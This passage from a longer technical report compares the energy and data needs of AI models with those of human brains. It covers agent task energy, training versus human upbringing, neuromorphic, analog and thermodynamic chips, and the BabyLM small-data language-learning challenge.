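Failed attempts use energy too. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) tested a model, Mistral Small 24B, that finished every task but got only 76 per cent of them right, so its energy per correct result was almost a third higher than its energy per finished task. If Hausfather's agent had the same success rate, its 150 Wh per attempt would become 197 Wh per correct result. Someone also has to check which results are right, and an hour of checking uses 20 Wh of brain energy.

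The human side depends just as much on what one counts:

| What is counted for seven hours of human work | Energy (Wh) |
|---|---|
| Extra energy the brain uses to concentrate | 7 |
| Whole brain | 140 |
| Whole brain and a 50-watt laptop | 490 |
| Whole resting body | 700 |
| Whole body for the full 24 hours | 2,400 |

The laptop alone uses more than twice as much energy as the brain. An agent that replaced both would probably save energy, if Couch's or Hausfather's estimates are right and one attempt is enough. But if the person stays at the desk and works on something else, the agent's energy use adds to theirs. Both men use their agents this way. Couch estimates 1,300 Wh for a median working day and Hausfather 3,000 Wh for an average one, which is more than his resting body uses in 24 hours. Neither measured whether those days produce enough extra work to make up for the added energy.

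### Training a model and raising a person

The figures so far leave out learning. Twenty years is about 175,000 hours, so a body running at 100 watts uses 17.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) by the age of 20, and a 20-watt brain uses 3.5 MWh. The figure for the body is a little too high, because children are smaller than adults.

Olin-Ammentorp compares 25 years of human life, or 22 MWh, with the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion parameters, and finds them about equal. By current standards that is a small model. The largest have more than a trillion parameters, and in the public data he used, training energy reaches billions of watt-hours. Companies seldom publish the figure for their newest models, so the last row of this table uses an invented training run in which a data centre draws 100 megawatts for 100 days:

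| Training run | Energy (MWh) | Equivalent 20-year-old bodies | Equivalent 20-year-old brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 10 billion parameters | 22 | 1.3 | 6 |
| A run of one billion watt-hours | 1,000 | 57 | 290 |
| Invented run, 100 MW for 100 days | 240,000 | 14,000 | 69,000 |

On these numbers, learning takes a large model thousands of times more energy than it takes a person.

Altman disputed this kind of comparison on 20 February 2026, at an event in New Delhi during the India AI Impact Summit. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, pointing to 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. According to Futurism, he called it unfair to compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question.

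He also included evolution. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that it took the hundred billion people who have ever lived, learning to avoid predators and to do science, to produce the person asking the question. But Fortune (2026) reports that he called the concern about electricity "fair" and said the world needed to move quickly to nuclear, wind or solar power.

Much of the criticism was moral. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, wrote that he did not want to see technology equated with human beings, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*. Futurism called the remarks tone-deaf and wrote that AI leaders often sound contemptuous of people.

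A child would eat just as much without ever learning to write reports, so a company that trains a model instead of hiring someone does not save the 17.5 MWh that person used growing up. The model's training adds to the world's energy use, and subtracting the energy of upbringing from it would mislead anyone planning power stations. Altman's comparison makes more sense as an estimate of how much energy each kind of learner needs to become skilled.

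Even then, the table shows that the large model uses thousands of times more energy in a like-for-like comparison. Including the energy used by past generations does not close the gap. If each of the hundred billion people who have ever lived used 17.5 MWh while growing up, and the total is divided equally among the 8 billion now alive, each living person's share is about 220 MWh, about a thousandth of the energy of the invented run. It is also hard to see why this energy should be counted only for people, since language models learn from text that people wrote and so also inherit the results of evolution and science.

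### Spreading the training over use

Altman's case is much stronger once use is counted, because a company can run many copies of a trained model at the same time, while a person can do only one job at a time. Someone who does one seven-hour job a day, 250 days a year for 40 years, does 10,000 jobs. Spread over those jobs, the energy used in an upbringing comes to 1,750 Wh per job for the whole body, or 350 Wh for the brain alone. Each figure is more than twice what the body or brain uses during the job itself.

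The hypothetical training run's energy per job would fall to 1,750 Wh after 137 million jobs and to 350 Wh after 690 million. If a million people each gave the model ten such jobs a day, it would reach the first figure in two weeks and the second in ten weeks. After that, the model would use less training energy per job than a person.

Chat needs many more uses to spread out the energy of training, because each use is so small. Bahi cites OpenAI's December 2024 figure of a billion ChatGPT messages a day. A year at that rate would spread the energy of the invented training run over 365 billion messages, at about 0.66 Wh each, which is twice the energy of the answer. Training and answering together would use 1 Wh per message, as much as the brain uses in three minutes. If the company replaced the model after three months, the training share would rise to 2.6 Wh per message.

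Developers often replace models, and a new model usually requires another large training run. A person's upbringing has to last a working lifetime, though the person keeps learning throughout. The number of times a model is used before it is replaced therefore matters as much as the size of its training run.

Measured energy use can replace some of these assumptions. *Green AI* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which about three-fifths of the energy used for machine learning went to inference and two-fifths to training. At that ratio, each joule of inference requires another two-thirds of a joule for training. Including training would raise the energy for a short chat answer from 0.34 to 0.57 Wh, and for Hausfather's agent prompt from 150 to 250 Wh. The ratio describes past machine learning as a whole, and training's share would be higher for a company that trained very large models for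 few customers.

A cruder method divides AI's total energy use equally among everyone alive, regardless of how much each person uses it. Bahi cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that data centres will use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, with servers built for AI taking 31 per cent. Those servers would draw an average of 20 gigawatts for training and inference together, about as much as a billion human brains. That is about 2.5 watts per person, an eighth of what a brain uses.

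### Food, schools and everything else a person learns

The comparison shifts in the model's favour if it includes the energy used to grow, transport and cook a person's food, which is more than the food itself contains. If this took ten joules for each joule eaten, which is only an assumption here, it would add 175 MWh to the 17.5 MWh of an upbringing.

Hausfather estimates that his agent use takes 1.1 MWh a year, about a tenth of an average US household's electricity. In a household of four with average use, a child's share of the electricity over 20 years would be 55 MWh. A teacher who spends 1,000 hours a year with a class of 25, at 100 watts, adds only about 50 kWh per pupil over 13 years, though heating the school would take more.

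Food, home and body add up to about 250 MWh. The hypothetical training run still uses almost 1,000 times as much energy, but the model's energy per job would match a person's after about 10 million jobs instead of 137 million.

A fair comparison should also count more energy on the machine's side. None of the per-task estimates Bahi collected includes the energy used to manufacture the chips, or to house and feed the engineers who design the models and the people who wrote the models' training text.

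Counting a person's skills beyond language makes the comparison more favourable to the brain. In the same 20 years, a child also learns to see, walk, use tools and get on with other people. If language and office skills accounted for a tenth of the brain's 3.5 MWh, they would have used 0.35 MWh, and the invented run would have used as much energy as about 690,000 such educations. But no single person has the range of skills a large language model has. A company that wanted a programmer, a translator, a lawyer and 97 other specialists would have to count 100 upbringings at 17.5 MWh each, or 1,750 MWh, which is about a 140th of the run's energy.

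## Hardware built to narrow the energy gap

Per joule, AI hardware in ordinary use does about 0.5 trillion multiply-accumulates, while a brain handles 3.5 trillion to 35 trillion spikes arriving at synapses. Chip companies are narrowing this gap mostly by improving conventional accelerators. A smaller group of engineers is instead copying features of the brain, such as storing parameters next to the circuits that use them and sending signals only when there is something to send.

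### The steady improvement of ordinary chips

The leading AI chips have become about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, doubling their efficiency every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). With 16-bit numbers, Nvidia's H100 can do up to 1.4 trillion FLOPs per joule and Meta's MTIA up to 2.1 trillion. An older Epoch AI analysis, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found that the efficiency of GPUs used for machine learning doubled every three years.

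Newer chips fit the faster estimate. Sharma gives 4 trillion FLOPs per joule for Nvidia's 2024 B200 at the same precision, nearly three times the H100's figure from two years earlier. Some of that increase may come from how manufacturers count peak performance.

If hardware in real use also improved by 40 per cent a year, it would reach the bottom of the brain's range in about 6 years and the top in about 13. At the older rate, it would take about 8 and 18 years. Olin-Ammentorp extrapolates from the Lincoln AI Computing Survey's data on 170 accelerators and similarly estimates that, within a decade, a digital multiplication could use no more energy than a synaptic event. These estimates depend on progress not slowing as chips approach their practical limits, which is uncertain.

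### Fewer bits and fewer operations

Much of the progress comes from changing how chips do arithmetic. Epoch AI reports that the raw number of operations GPUs do per second has grown by about 20 per cent a year. Further gains came from tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers at once, and from using lower-precision numbers.

Lower precision saves energy in both loading a model and doing its arithmetic. Storing the earlier example's 8 billion parameters in 4 bits each instead of 16 shrinks the model from 16 gigabytes to 4 and cuts the energy needed to load it once from 1.5 joules to 0.37. The arithmetic improves by a larger factor, because the multiplier designs that Carlsmith describes erase 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the erasures per multiplication from 2,048 to 128.

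A whole system saves less energy, because some values need to stay precise and the rest of the machine still draws power. *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (Dos Santos Ferreira, Paleyes and Lawrence, 2026) cites work in which quantisation (converting a model to lower precision) raised the energy efficiency of inference by up to 70 per cent, or about 40 per cent less energy per answer, without making the results worse. The paper's own experiments showed that parameter and FLOP counts can be unreliable guides to energy use.

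A second way to save energy is to skip zeros. When a unit in a neural network outputs zero, every product that depends on it is also zero, so an ideal chip would neither do those multiplications nor fetch the parameters for them. If 80 per cent of the outputs were zero, it would do a fifth of the work.

GPUs get only part of this saving. In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain that a GPU's threads work in lockstep, so a thread that gets a zero has to wait for the others. GPU memory is also built to deliver long runs of consecutive numbers, but the zeros are scattered. Removing whole blocks of values is easier for a GPU, but tends to harm the model more than removing scattered values.

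Mixture-of-experts models skip work in a way that suits GPUs better. They contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a small gating network picks a few of them for each token. Each expert's parameters can be stored together in memory. A model with 100 billion parameters that used only 5 billion for each token would do a twentieth of the multiplications. It would also read fewer parameters from memory, but this saving is smaller with many users, because their tokens go to different experts and fewer requests share each load. The hardware also has to store all 100 billion parameters.

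In June 2026, Nvidia advertised that its GB300 NVL72 system delivers up to 50 times as much throughput per megawatt on mixture-of-experts models as systems of the H100's generation. That figure is the manufacturer's best case. Three years of progress at 40 per cent a year would give less than a threefold gain, so if the claim is right, most of the improvement must come from other sources, probably lower precision, better software and faster links between the system's 72 GPUs.

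### NorthPole: memory beside the arithmetic

IBM's NorthPole chip copies the brain by keeping memory and computation together. It has 256 cores, each with its own arithmetic units and 0.75 megabytes of memory. The parameters stay in the cores while the model runs, and only inputs and outputs move on or off the chip. It is otherwise an ordinary digital chip. It doesn't use spikes, and it runs models trained on other hardware.

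Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024), in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on 16 NorthPole cards, with most cards holding one layer of the network. They compared it with the same model on several GPUs. The energy figures below are their power figures divided by tokens per second:

| Chip | Requests served together | Time per token for each user | Energy per token | Energy relative to NorthPole |
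|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole | 28 | 1.0 ms | 0.024 J | 1 |
| H100 | 1 | 2.5 ms | 1.72 J | 73 |
| H100 | 16 | 4.8 ms | 0.21 J | 8.8 |
| L4, a low-power GPU | 64 | 46 ms | 0.052 J | 2.2 |

The 73-fold advantage applies only when an H100 serves one person, and even then it is probably too high. Appuswamy and colleagues could not measure GPU power at each batch size, so they assumed that every GPU drew its rated maximum, which is 700 watts for the H100. On the power curve in *The 1/W Law*, an H100 serving one request draws about 300 watts, which would reduce the advantage to about 31-fold. A full batch reduces a GPU's energy use per token but slows the output to each user. NorthPole's energy advantage over a GPU with a full batch is small, but on this model it gives each user tokens 47 times as fast.

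NorthPole also worked at lower precision, using 4-bit numbers almost throughout, while the GPUs had to use 16 bits for intermediate values because no software existed for 4-bit ones. Appuswamy and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the speed of NorthPole's on-chip memory. The lower precision reduced accuracy only slightly. The model solved 29.2 per cent of a set of Python programming problems, compared with 30.0 per cent at full precision on a GPU. Both scores are low because IBM cut the model's training short to concentrate on the hardware.

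NorthPole achieved this even though its older manufacturing process put it at a disadvantage to the GPUs. The Next Platform reports that in an earlier image-recognition test, NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule as Nvidia's V100, which is similar in size, transistor count and manufacturing process.

NorthPole's main weakness is its limited memory. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that needed 84 cards in six servers to run a model with 8 billion parameters. The model was adapted to 4-bit parameters with two weeks of extra training on eight H100 GPUs, after which it averaged 56.8 on 19 tests, against 56.4 for the original. The system served 28 people at once at 2.8 milliseconds per token and drew 10 kilowatts.

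At 9,552 output tokens a second, that is about 1 joule per token. The H100 in the earlier example used an estimated 0.18 joules per token, including idle time and cooling, when 64 people shared it to run a model of the same size. The figures are hard to compare because IBM's covers whole servers, the H100's is a calculation, and IBM's users got their tokens about six times as fast. But they suggest that NorthPole's efficiency lead disappears when a model needs dozens of chips and its users don't need the speed.

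Larger models make this worse. DeBole and colleagues calculate that a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters would need 440 cards, because every expert must stay on a chip even when no token is using it. The memory also has to hold the users' KV caches, so doubling conversation length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens halved the number of people the system could serve. Holding the lowest estimate of the brain's capacity, 59 terabytes, would take about 300,000 cards, which would draw 13 megawatts at the 42 watts each card used in the 2024 test.

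### Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2: sending only spikes

Spiking chips copy the brain more closely. Each artificial neuron keeps a running total of its inputs, sends a spike when the total passes a threshold, and then resets. A neuron that isn't spiking creates almost no work for the neurons it connects to. Intel's Loihi 2 divides its neurons among 120 cores, each with its own memory. The original Loihi sent only all-or-nothing spikes, but Loihi 2 can also send spikes that carry a number, according to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024).

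Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a 370-million-parameter language model to the chip. Each parameter is zero or a positive or negative number of fixed size, so the chip can add or subtract instead of multiplying. The model also replaces the growing KV cache with a fixed-size memory of the text so far.

Loihi 2 used an estimated 0.41 joules per token to run a language model. Two ordinary language models with 400 and 500 million parameters used 0.72 to 1.2 joules per token on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices. An H100 needed about 10 joules per token to run the Loihi model for a single user, but data-centre GPUs perform worst when serving one user. When the H100 processed a prompt of 16,000 tokens, it used a quarter of Loihi 2's energy per token.

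The twofold advantage over the Jetson is weaker than it looks. The Loihi 2 figures are preliminary estimates, and the models on the Jetson used 16-bit numbers, so quantisation would probably have cut their energy use. The model on Loihi 2 was also less accurate, averaging about 40 per cent on six multiple-choice tests, compared with 51 per cent for the 500-million-parameter model on the Jetson. Guessing would score about 33 per cent.

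Richter and colleagues tried to make better use of the chip by training the same model to produce more zeros. They added a threshold before each layer, below which values become zero, and let training adjust the threshold. To estimate the speed-up from the zeros they used

speed-up = 1/r × 1/(0.8 + 0.2ρ)

where r is the share of multiply-accumulates that remain and ρ is the share of values that chips still have to send to one another. The 0.2 reflects earlier measurements in which traffic between chips reduced speed by about 20 per cent. With r at 0.20 and ρ at 0.67, the model would run 5.4 times as fast. Since Loihi 2 draws roughly constant power, its energy use would fall by the same factor, to 0.075 joules per token. This is a projection from the dense model's measurements. The average score on four tests fell from 41.9 to 39.7 per cent, and guessing would score about 31 per cent on them.

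SpiNNaker2, which has many small processors on one chip, also uses little energy when handling single requests. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) reports 65 millijoules per inference for a language model, one-eighteenth of what a GPU used. In one training test, the chip used an eighth of the energy of a V100 GPU but was much slower.

Some of the largest energy savings come from very small networks. In *Hardware-Aware Fine-Tuning of Spiking Q-Networks on the SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Platform* (2025), the SpiNNaker2 chip used a 24th of the energy of a GTX 1650, a cheap graphics card, to balance a simulated pole on a cart, and a 32nd to swing up a jointed arm. The card had very little to do and drew only a little over 7 watts, about a tenth of its maximum. Any GPU looks inefficient when most of its arithmetic units are idle.

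A general-purpose processor is a stronger competitor than a GPU for such tasks. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) measured a simulation that took 15 to 18 joules on a GPU but 2.1 to 2.6 on a general-purpose processor. SpiNNaker2 used less energy than either for the simulation itself and ran each step in 5 to 12 microseconds, compared with 1 to 2.4 milliseconds for the others. But loading the network and exchanging data took 10 to 100 times as much energy on SpiNNaker2 as on the conventional machines, which reduced its advantage.

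Measurements can also leave out the chip's constant power draw. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) found that Loihi 2 used substantially less dynamic energy, which excludes this draw, than a GPU on a task that describes images with a small set of active features, although the GPU was faster. In published Loihi 2 measurements, the constant draw made up 58 to 88 per cent of the total, so comparing total energy could give a quite different result.

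### Savings that exist only on paper

Many papers on spiking networks don't measure energy. Oh and Lee (2026), in *SpikeBill*, surveyed 17 recent papers on spiking transformers and language models and found no measurements on neuromorphic hardware. Thirteen of the papers estimated energy by multiplying the number of synaptic events by 0.9 pJ, the energy of one addition in Horowitz's 2014 table. This estimate leaves out the energy needed to read parameters from memory, deliver spikes and keep the chip switched on.

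Oh and Lee built a simulator that adds these costs. For one image-recognition network, the Spike-driven Transformer, the energy per image on Loihi 2 grew like this:

| What the estimate includes | Energy per image (mJ) |
|---|---|
| The original paper's estimate | 4.5 |
| One addition for every spike that reaches a synapse | 8.5 |
| Also reading each parameter from on-chip memory | 185 |
| Also updating neurons and delivering spikes | 249 |
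| Also the constant power of the 164 chips needed | 353 |

The final figure is 78 times the original. For two other networks the increases were 42-fold and 30-fold, and even under the most favourable assumptions all three increases were at least tenfold. After the corrections, the network with the lowest published estimate needed more energy than another network.

These figures come from simulations, and Oh and Lee fitted the energy values for Loihi 2 to one published measurement. The same settings underestimated the power of another published network by a factor of 11 to 22, so the corrected figures could still be too low. Oh and Lee didn't recalculate the energy use of ordinary networks, which also appear to use less energy when only arithmetic is counted.

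Their simulator estimates that a synaptic event on Loihi 2 uses about 23 pJ, compared with 0.03 to 0.3 pJ in a brain. The chip's memory is close to its arithmetic, but the chip has to read a parameter for each event, while a GPU can spread each read over a full batch of inputs. Sharma's figure for AI hardware in real use works out to 2 pJ per multiply-accumulate. On these numbers, a network on Loihi 2 would have to skip more than nine-tenths of an ordinary network's operations to use less energy than the ordinary network would in a busy data centre.

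A spiking network does not save energy on an ordinary chip either. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) describes a spiking language model with 194 million parameters that used about 2.8 joules per token on a graphics card, roughly three times as much as a similarly sized version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The energy figures are rough, but the spiking model was also four times slower, because its neurons update one step after another and the card works best on large grids of numbers.

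### Analog arrays: computing inside the memory

A synapse stores a strength and applies it in the same place, and analog in-memory computing does the same with electrical components. Engineers put a memory cell at each crossing in a grid of wires and set the cell's conductance, or how easily it conducts electricity, to represent one parameter. Inputs arrive as voltages on the rows. The current through each cell is the voltage multiplied by the conductance, and the currents from all the cells in a column add up in their shared wire.

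Suppose one cell passes 5 microamps per volt and another passes 3. With 0.2 volts on the first and 0.1 on the second, the column carries 1.0 plus 0.3, or 1.3 microamps. This current is the weighted sum a neural network needs, and the grid computes it without fetching any parameters.

Because the rest of the computer is digital, converters at the edges of the grid have to turn the inputs into voltages and the currents back into numbers, which uses energy. If a converter uses 10 pJ to read a column of 256 cells, it adds only about 0.04 pJ per multiply-accumulate. But a longer column produces a wider range of totals, so it needs a more precise converter, which uses more energy. Random variation between cells also limits precision.

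Olin-Ammentorp thinks analog arrays could perform a synaptic operation with orders of magnitude less energy than digital circuits. But he says this advantage has shrunk because converting signals between analog and digital uses energy and low-precision digital arithmetic has become more efficient. He concludes that analog arrays can succeed only if signals stay analog throughout or designers find ways to convert them with less energy, such as representing a number by the timing of a pulse instead of its size. His review includes no measured comparison with a GPU, so the saving is still a forecast.

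The memory cells also have drawbacks. In ReRAM, a type of memory that stores values as electrical resistance, engineers have separately achieved many resistance levels, long life, stability and large arrays, but have found it difficult to combine them in one commercial system. Flash memory, the kind in phones and memory cards, is cheap and dense, but wears out after a limited number of rewrites.

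### Using heat as a source of randomness

Thermodynamic computers use noise that other chips spend energy to suppress. They resemble the brain only loosely, though synapses also release their chemicals partly at random. They are designed for sampling, which means picking one result at random from many, with likelier results picked more often, as image generators do. A GPU has to calculate both the probabilities and the random numbers, while a thermodynamic computer would get its randomness from heat.

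The basic part in one design is a probabilistic bit, or p-bit, which heat flips back and forth between 0 and 1. If state 1 has an energy lower than state 0 by an amount E, the chance of finding the bit in state 1 is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−E/kT))

The chance is one half when E is zero and 90 per cent when E is 2.2 kT. Engineers connect many such parts so that the lowest-energy combinations are the most likely answers, let the device settle, and read its state. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) explains that holding some bits fixed makes the others settle into combinations that fit them, so a device can take an input as well as produce an output.

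Whitelam (2025), in *Generative thermodynamic computing*, applies the idea to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture appears. An ordinary diffusion model uses a neural network to compute each step, but in Whitelam's design the connections between the device's parts replace the network, so the physics of the device removes the noise.

*Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* mentions simulations in which devices of this kind used between a ten-thousandth and a millionth of a GPU's energy, and *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates an energy-efficiency gain of more than seven orders of magnitude over a digital network on a simple example. Neither figure was measured on a working device. The hardware is at an early stage, with *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable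 energy-defined sampling* dating from October 2026.

Some designs would also leave most of the work to a GPU. In *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026), a probabilistic computer does the random sampling, but at every step it passes its state to a neural network on a GPU. If the network used 90 per cent of the total energy, even sampling that used no energy would save only 10 per cent.

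### Dense memory and learning on the chip

New hardware also has to compete with GPUs that keep improving. If GPUs become 40 per cent more efficient each year, NorthPole's 2.2-fold lead over a fully loaded L4 would last a little over two years, and a 31-fold lead would last about ten. IBM could regain some of the lead by building NorthPole with a newer process, but it would have to keep doing so and pay for it from far fewer chip sales than Nvidia has.

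Software also makes switching hardware harder. Abreu and colleagues had to write low-level code for Loihi 2 and replace operations that the chip lacks, including the square root. Most AI researchers write code for GPUs, and few people work on improving a model that runs only on rare hardware.

Olin-Ammentorp argues that brain-inspired research should therefore stop concentrating on more efficient multiply-accumulates, which industry is already pursuing aggressively. He recommends work on combining computation with dense, inexpensive memory, on learning inside the chip, and on avoiding conversions between analog and digital signals. He also thinks tests on MNIST, a 30-year-old set of handwritten digits, are not enough to show that a technique can handle modern AI.

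The NorthPole results support him on memory. NorthPole has fast memory beside its arithmetic units, but so little of it that matching the brain's capacity would take hundreds of thousands of cards. Three racks of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs could hold the same amount, but reading from their separate memory chips uses a lot of energy. No current chip has memory that is both as compact and as close to the computation as a synapse.

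One of his suggestions is to keep a model's long-term knowledge in flash memory, which manufacturers can stack in many layers. Flash can be rewritten only a limited number of times, but that would matter little if the parameters that store this knowledge seldom changed. Smaller amounts of more durable memory would hold recent experience. The energy case is strongest for machines that serve one user at a time, such as robots, because they can't process many users' requests in one batch.

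Learning on the chip could also save energy. During training, a digital chip has to store intermediate results and move them back through the network to work out how to change each parameter. Some analog arrays can get this information from how the circuit's output responds to a small change, which could eliminate much of that data movement. Such chips could also adapt to a new place or a damaged sensor without returning to the data centre. Olin-Ammentorp does not recommend on-chip learning for every product, since users of a public chatbot that kept learning from them might be able to undo its safety training.

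## How much data people and machines need

More efficient chips reduce the energy used in training, but not the amount of text a model has to read. People's advantage over machines is much larger in data than in energy per operation. A leading language model trains on tens of thousands to perhaps a million times as many words as a person encounters while growing up.

### Counting the words

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, made one such estimate in June 2026 in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Being awake 16 hours a day for 18 years adds up to about 105,000 hours, which gives roughly 200 million words by adulthood. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the difference "close to a million fold".

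By his own figures, a ratio of one million is near the top of the range. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times 200 million words, and the ratio reaches a million only at 200 trillion tokens. He also counts each word as one token. At 0.75 words per token, 10 trillion tokens is 7.5 trillion words, which lowers the bottom of the range to about 38,000.

Patel's figure for people may be too high, which would widen the gap again. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) cites research estimating that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech, which comes to 36 to 126 million over 18 years. This count leaves out reading, which Patel includes and which matters more as children get older. The amount of speech that adults address directly to a child can also vary tenfold or more between cultures and between richer and poorer families.

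In August 2026, news stories reported that babies are still far better than AI models at learning language. The stories were not based on a new experiment. Wilkins (2026) summarised a feature for which MIT Technology Review had interviewed several researchers, in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*. One of them, Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford University, said that toddlers start producing sentences after taking in 10 to 30 million words, and that GPT-2 trained on 30 million words would be "a nonsense generator".

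The table compares these counts with the training data of three generations of language models. The figure for Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model from 2022, comes from the website of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train models on small amounts of text.

| Learner | Words | Multiple of 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Toddler who is starting to speak in sentences | 10–30 million | 0.1–0.3 |
| Child of 12 | 24–84 million | 0.24–0.84 |
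| Adult, by Patel's estimate | 200 million | 2 |
| BERT, a Google model from 2018 | over 3 billion | over 30 |
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 14,000 |
| Leading model, at 10 trillion tokens | 7.5 trillion | 75,000 |
| Leading model, at 100 trillion tokens | 75 trillion | 750,000 |

Part of the gap in data exists because the learners at the bottom of the table learn far more than those at the top. A leading model can write in dozens of languages, program, and discuss tax law, and nobody learns all of that from 200 million words.

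Patel thinks breadth explains only part of the difference, because models also need a lot of data for each further skill. By his account, AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts per skill to write example answers and marking schemes. Models then practise by reinforcement learning, in which they try a task many times and training adjusts their parameters to make successful attempts more likely. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while one common training method has the model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times.

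This is a better comparison than the raw word count because both learners already have a general education when it begins. But an expert's worked example takes human time to produce, while a model's thousandth attempt at a problem takes only computing. Patel also doesn't measure how well a model would do with fewer examples, so his argument shows how much data companies use but not how much they need.

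### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM competition compares what language models learn from a fixed amount of data. Since 2023, its organisers have invited teams to train the best model they can on at most 100 million words, a limit rounded up from the 84 million words a talkative 12-year-old has heard. A smaller track allows 10 million words, about what a child hears in the first two to five years. One purpose is to produce models that scientists can sensibly compare with people. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, argue that human-scale models are important for psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language.

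The first training set only roughly resembled a child's experience. About 56 per cent of it was transcribed or scripted speech, and nearly a third of the whole set was film and television subtitles. Speech addressed to children made up 5 per cent, because researchers have transcribed fewer than 10 million words of it. The rest included children's books, older literature and Wikipedia.

The organisers scored the models on four sets of tests:

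- BLiMP measures grammar with pairs of nearly identical sentences, of which only one is correct, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets the point if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability.
- A supplement to BLiMP covers dialogue and questions. If one speaker asks "Can I ...", for instance, the reply should start with "You" and not "I".
- GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same. The small models get some extra training on each task before the test.
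- MSGS checks which of two rules a model learns when its examples fit both. Suppose that every example sentence with an adjective also contains the word "the". The test then uses sentences like "A big dog barked" to see whether the model learned to look for adjectives or for "the". A score of 1 means that it always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 that it always follows the superficial one.

Thirty-one teams took part in the first round. The winner, ELC-BERT, scored higher overall than Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters that Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 15,000 times as many words:

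| Test | ELC-BERT | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| BLiMP supplement | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| GLUE | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| MSGS | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Weighted total | 0.74 | 0.71 |

ELC-BERT's overall lead over Llama 2 comes from MSGS, which counts for a fifth of the total score. Its higher MSGS score adds about 0.04 to the lead, Llama 2's better GLUE score takes away about 0.02, and the two grammar tests add less than 0.01. Still, the MSGS result is impressive, since earlier work found that similar networks needed more than a billion words before they favoured grammatical rules.

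The contest also suited small models in some ways. Llama 2 had to do the GLUE tasks using only a few examples in its input, without the extra training that ELC-BERT received. The organisers also removed test questions containing words that appeared fewer than twice in the 10-million-word training set. Llama 2's makers also built it for many tasks that these tests don't measure.

ELC-BERT's BLiMP score fell only from 0.85 to 0.80 when it was trained on a tenth of the text. This is consistent with Frank's remark about nonsense, because BLiMP tests whether a model can recognise the better of two sentences, which is easier than producing a sensible one, as toddlers do.

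ELC-BERT needed relatively few words but a lot of computing. It went through its 100 million words more than 450 times, so it processed about 44 billion words, roughly 220 times Patel's figure for a childhood. Warstadt and colleagues point out that people do replay some memories, but they don't find it plausible that children learn through hundreds of repetitions. The second bird-naming program similarly used each photograph 100 times.

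### What worked and what failed

Teachers usually start with easy material, and 13 of the 31 teams in the first BabyLM round tried a similar kind of curriculum with their models. They ordered the text by sentence length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or how hard it was for another model to predict. Most of these attempts brought no consistent improvement. One entry, CLIMB, tried many curricula systematically and found none that helped across the tests.

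Curricula were again the most popular approach in 2024 and did no better. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) linked them to scores about 3.6 points lower, though this effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Building human-like assumptions about language into the model was associated with a drop of 7.3 points. Changes to the training task, the network's design or the choice of text were associated with gains of 3.5 to 4.8 points.

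Adding images didn't help either. Only three teams entered the 2024 track for models that learn from both pictures and text, and none beat the organisers' baseline models, so nobody won. The only entry in 2025 also fell short. The track's rules may be partly responsible, because teams had to use image data that the organisers had already processed. A model described in a 2025 workshop paper did beat the baselines, using a better way of combining words and pictures. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether a child's eyesight helps with learning language.

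GPT-BERT won in 2024 by learning both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. It scored 86.1 per cent on BLiMP, only 2.5 points below people. Learning grammar, at least as these tests measure it, seems to take no more words than a child hears.

World knowledge was much harder for the models to learn. The 2024 round added EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge in which guessing scores 50 per cent. Most models scored close to that, and the best, GPT-BERT, reached 58.4 per cent. Either the training text didn't contain the knowledge, or current networks learn grammar more easily than facts about objects and people.

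In-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, also seems to need more text. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) wanted to test models on it in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, but found that 100 million words were too few. They cite research showing that the circuits behind in-context learning develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 9 to 19 times what Patel's adult has heard and read. A child can follow an example after hearing far fewer words. Another study at the workshop found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation.

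### Fewer repetitions

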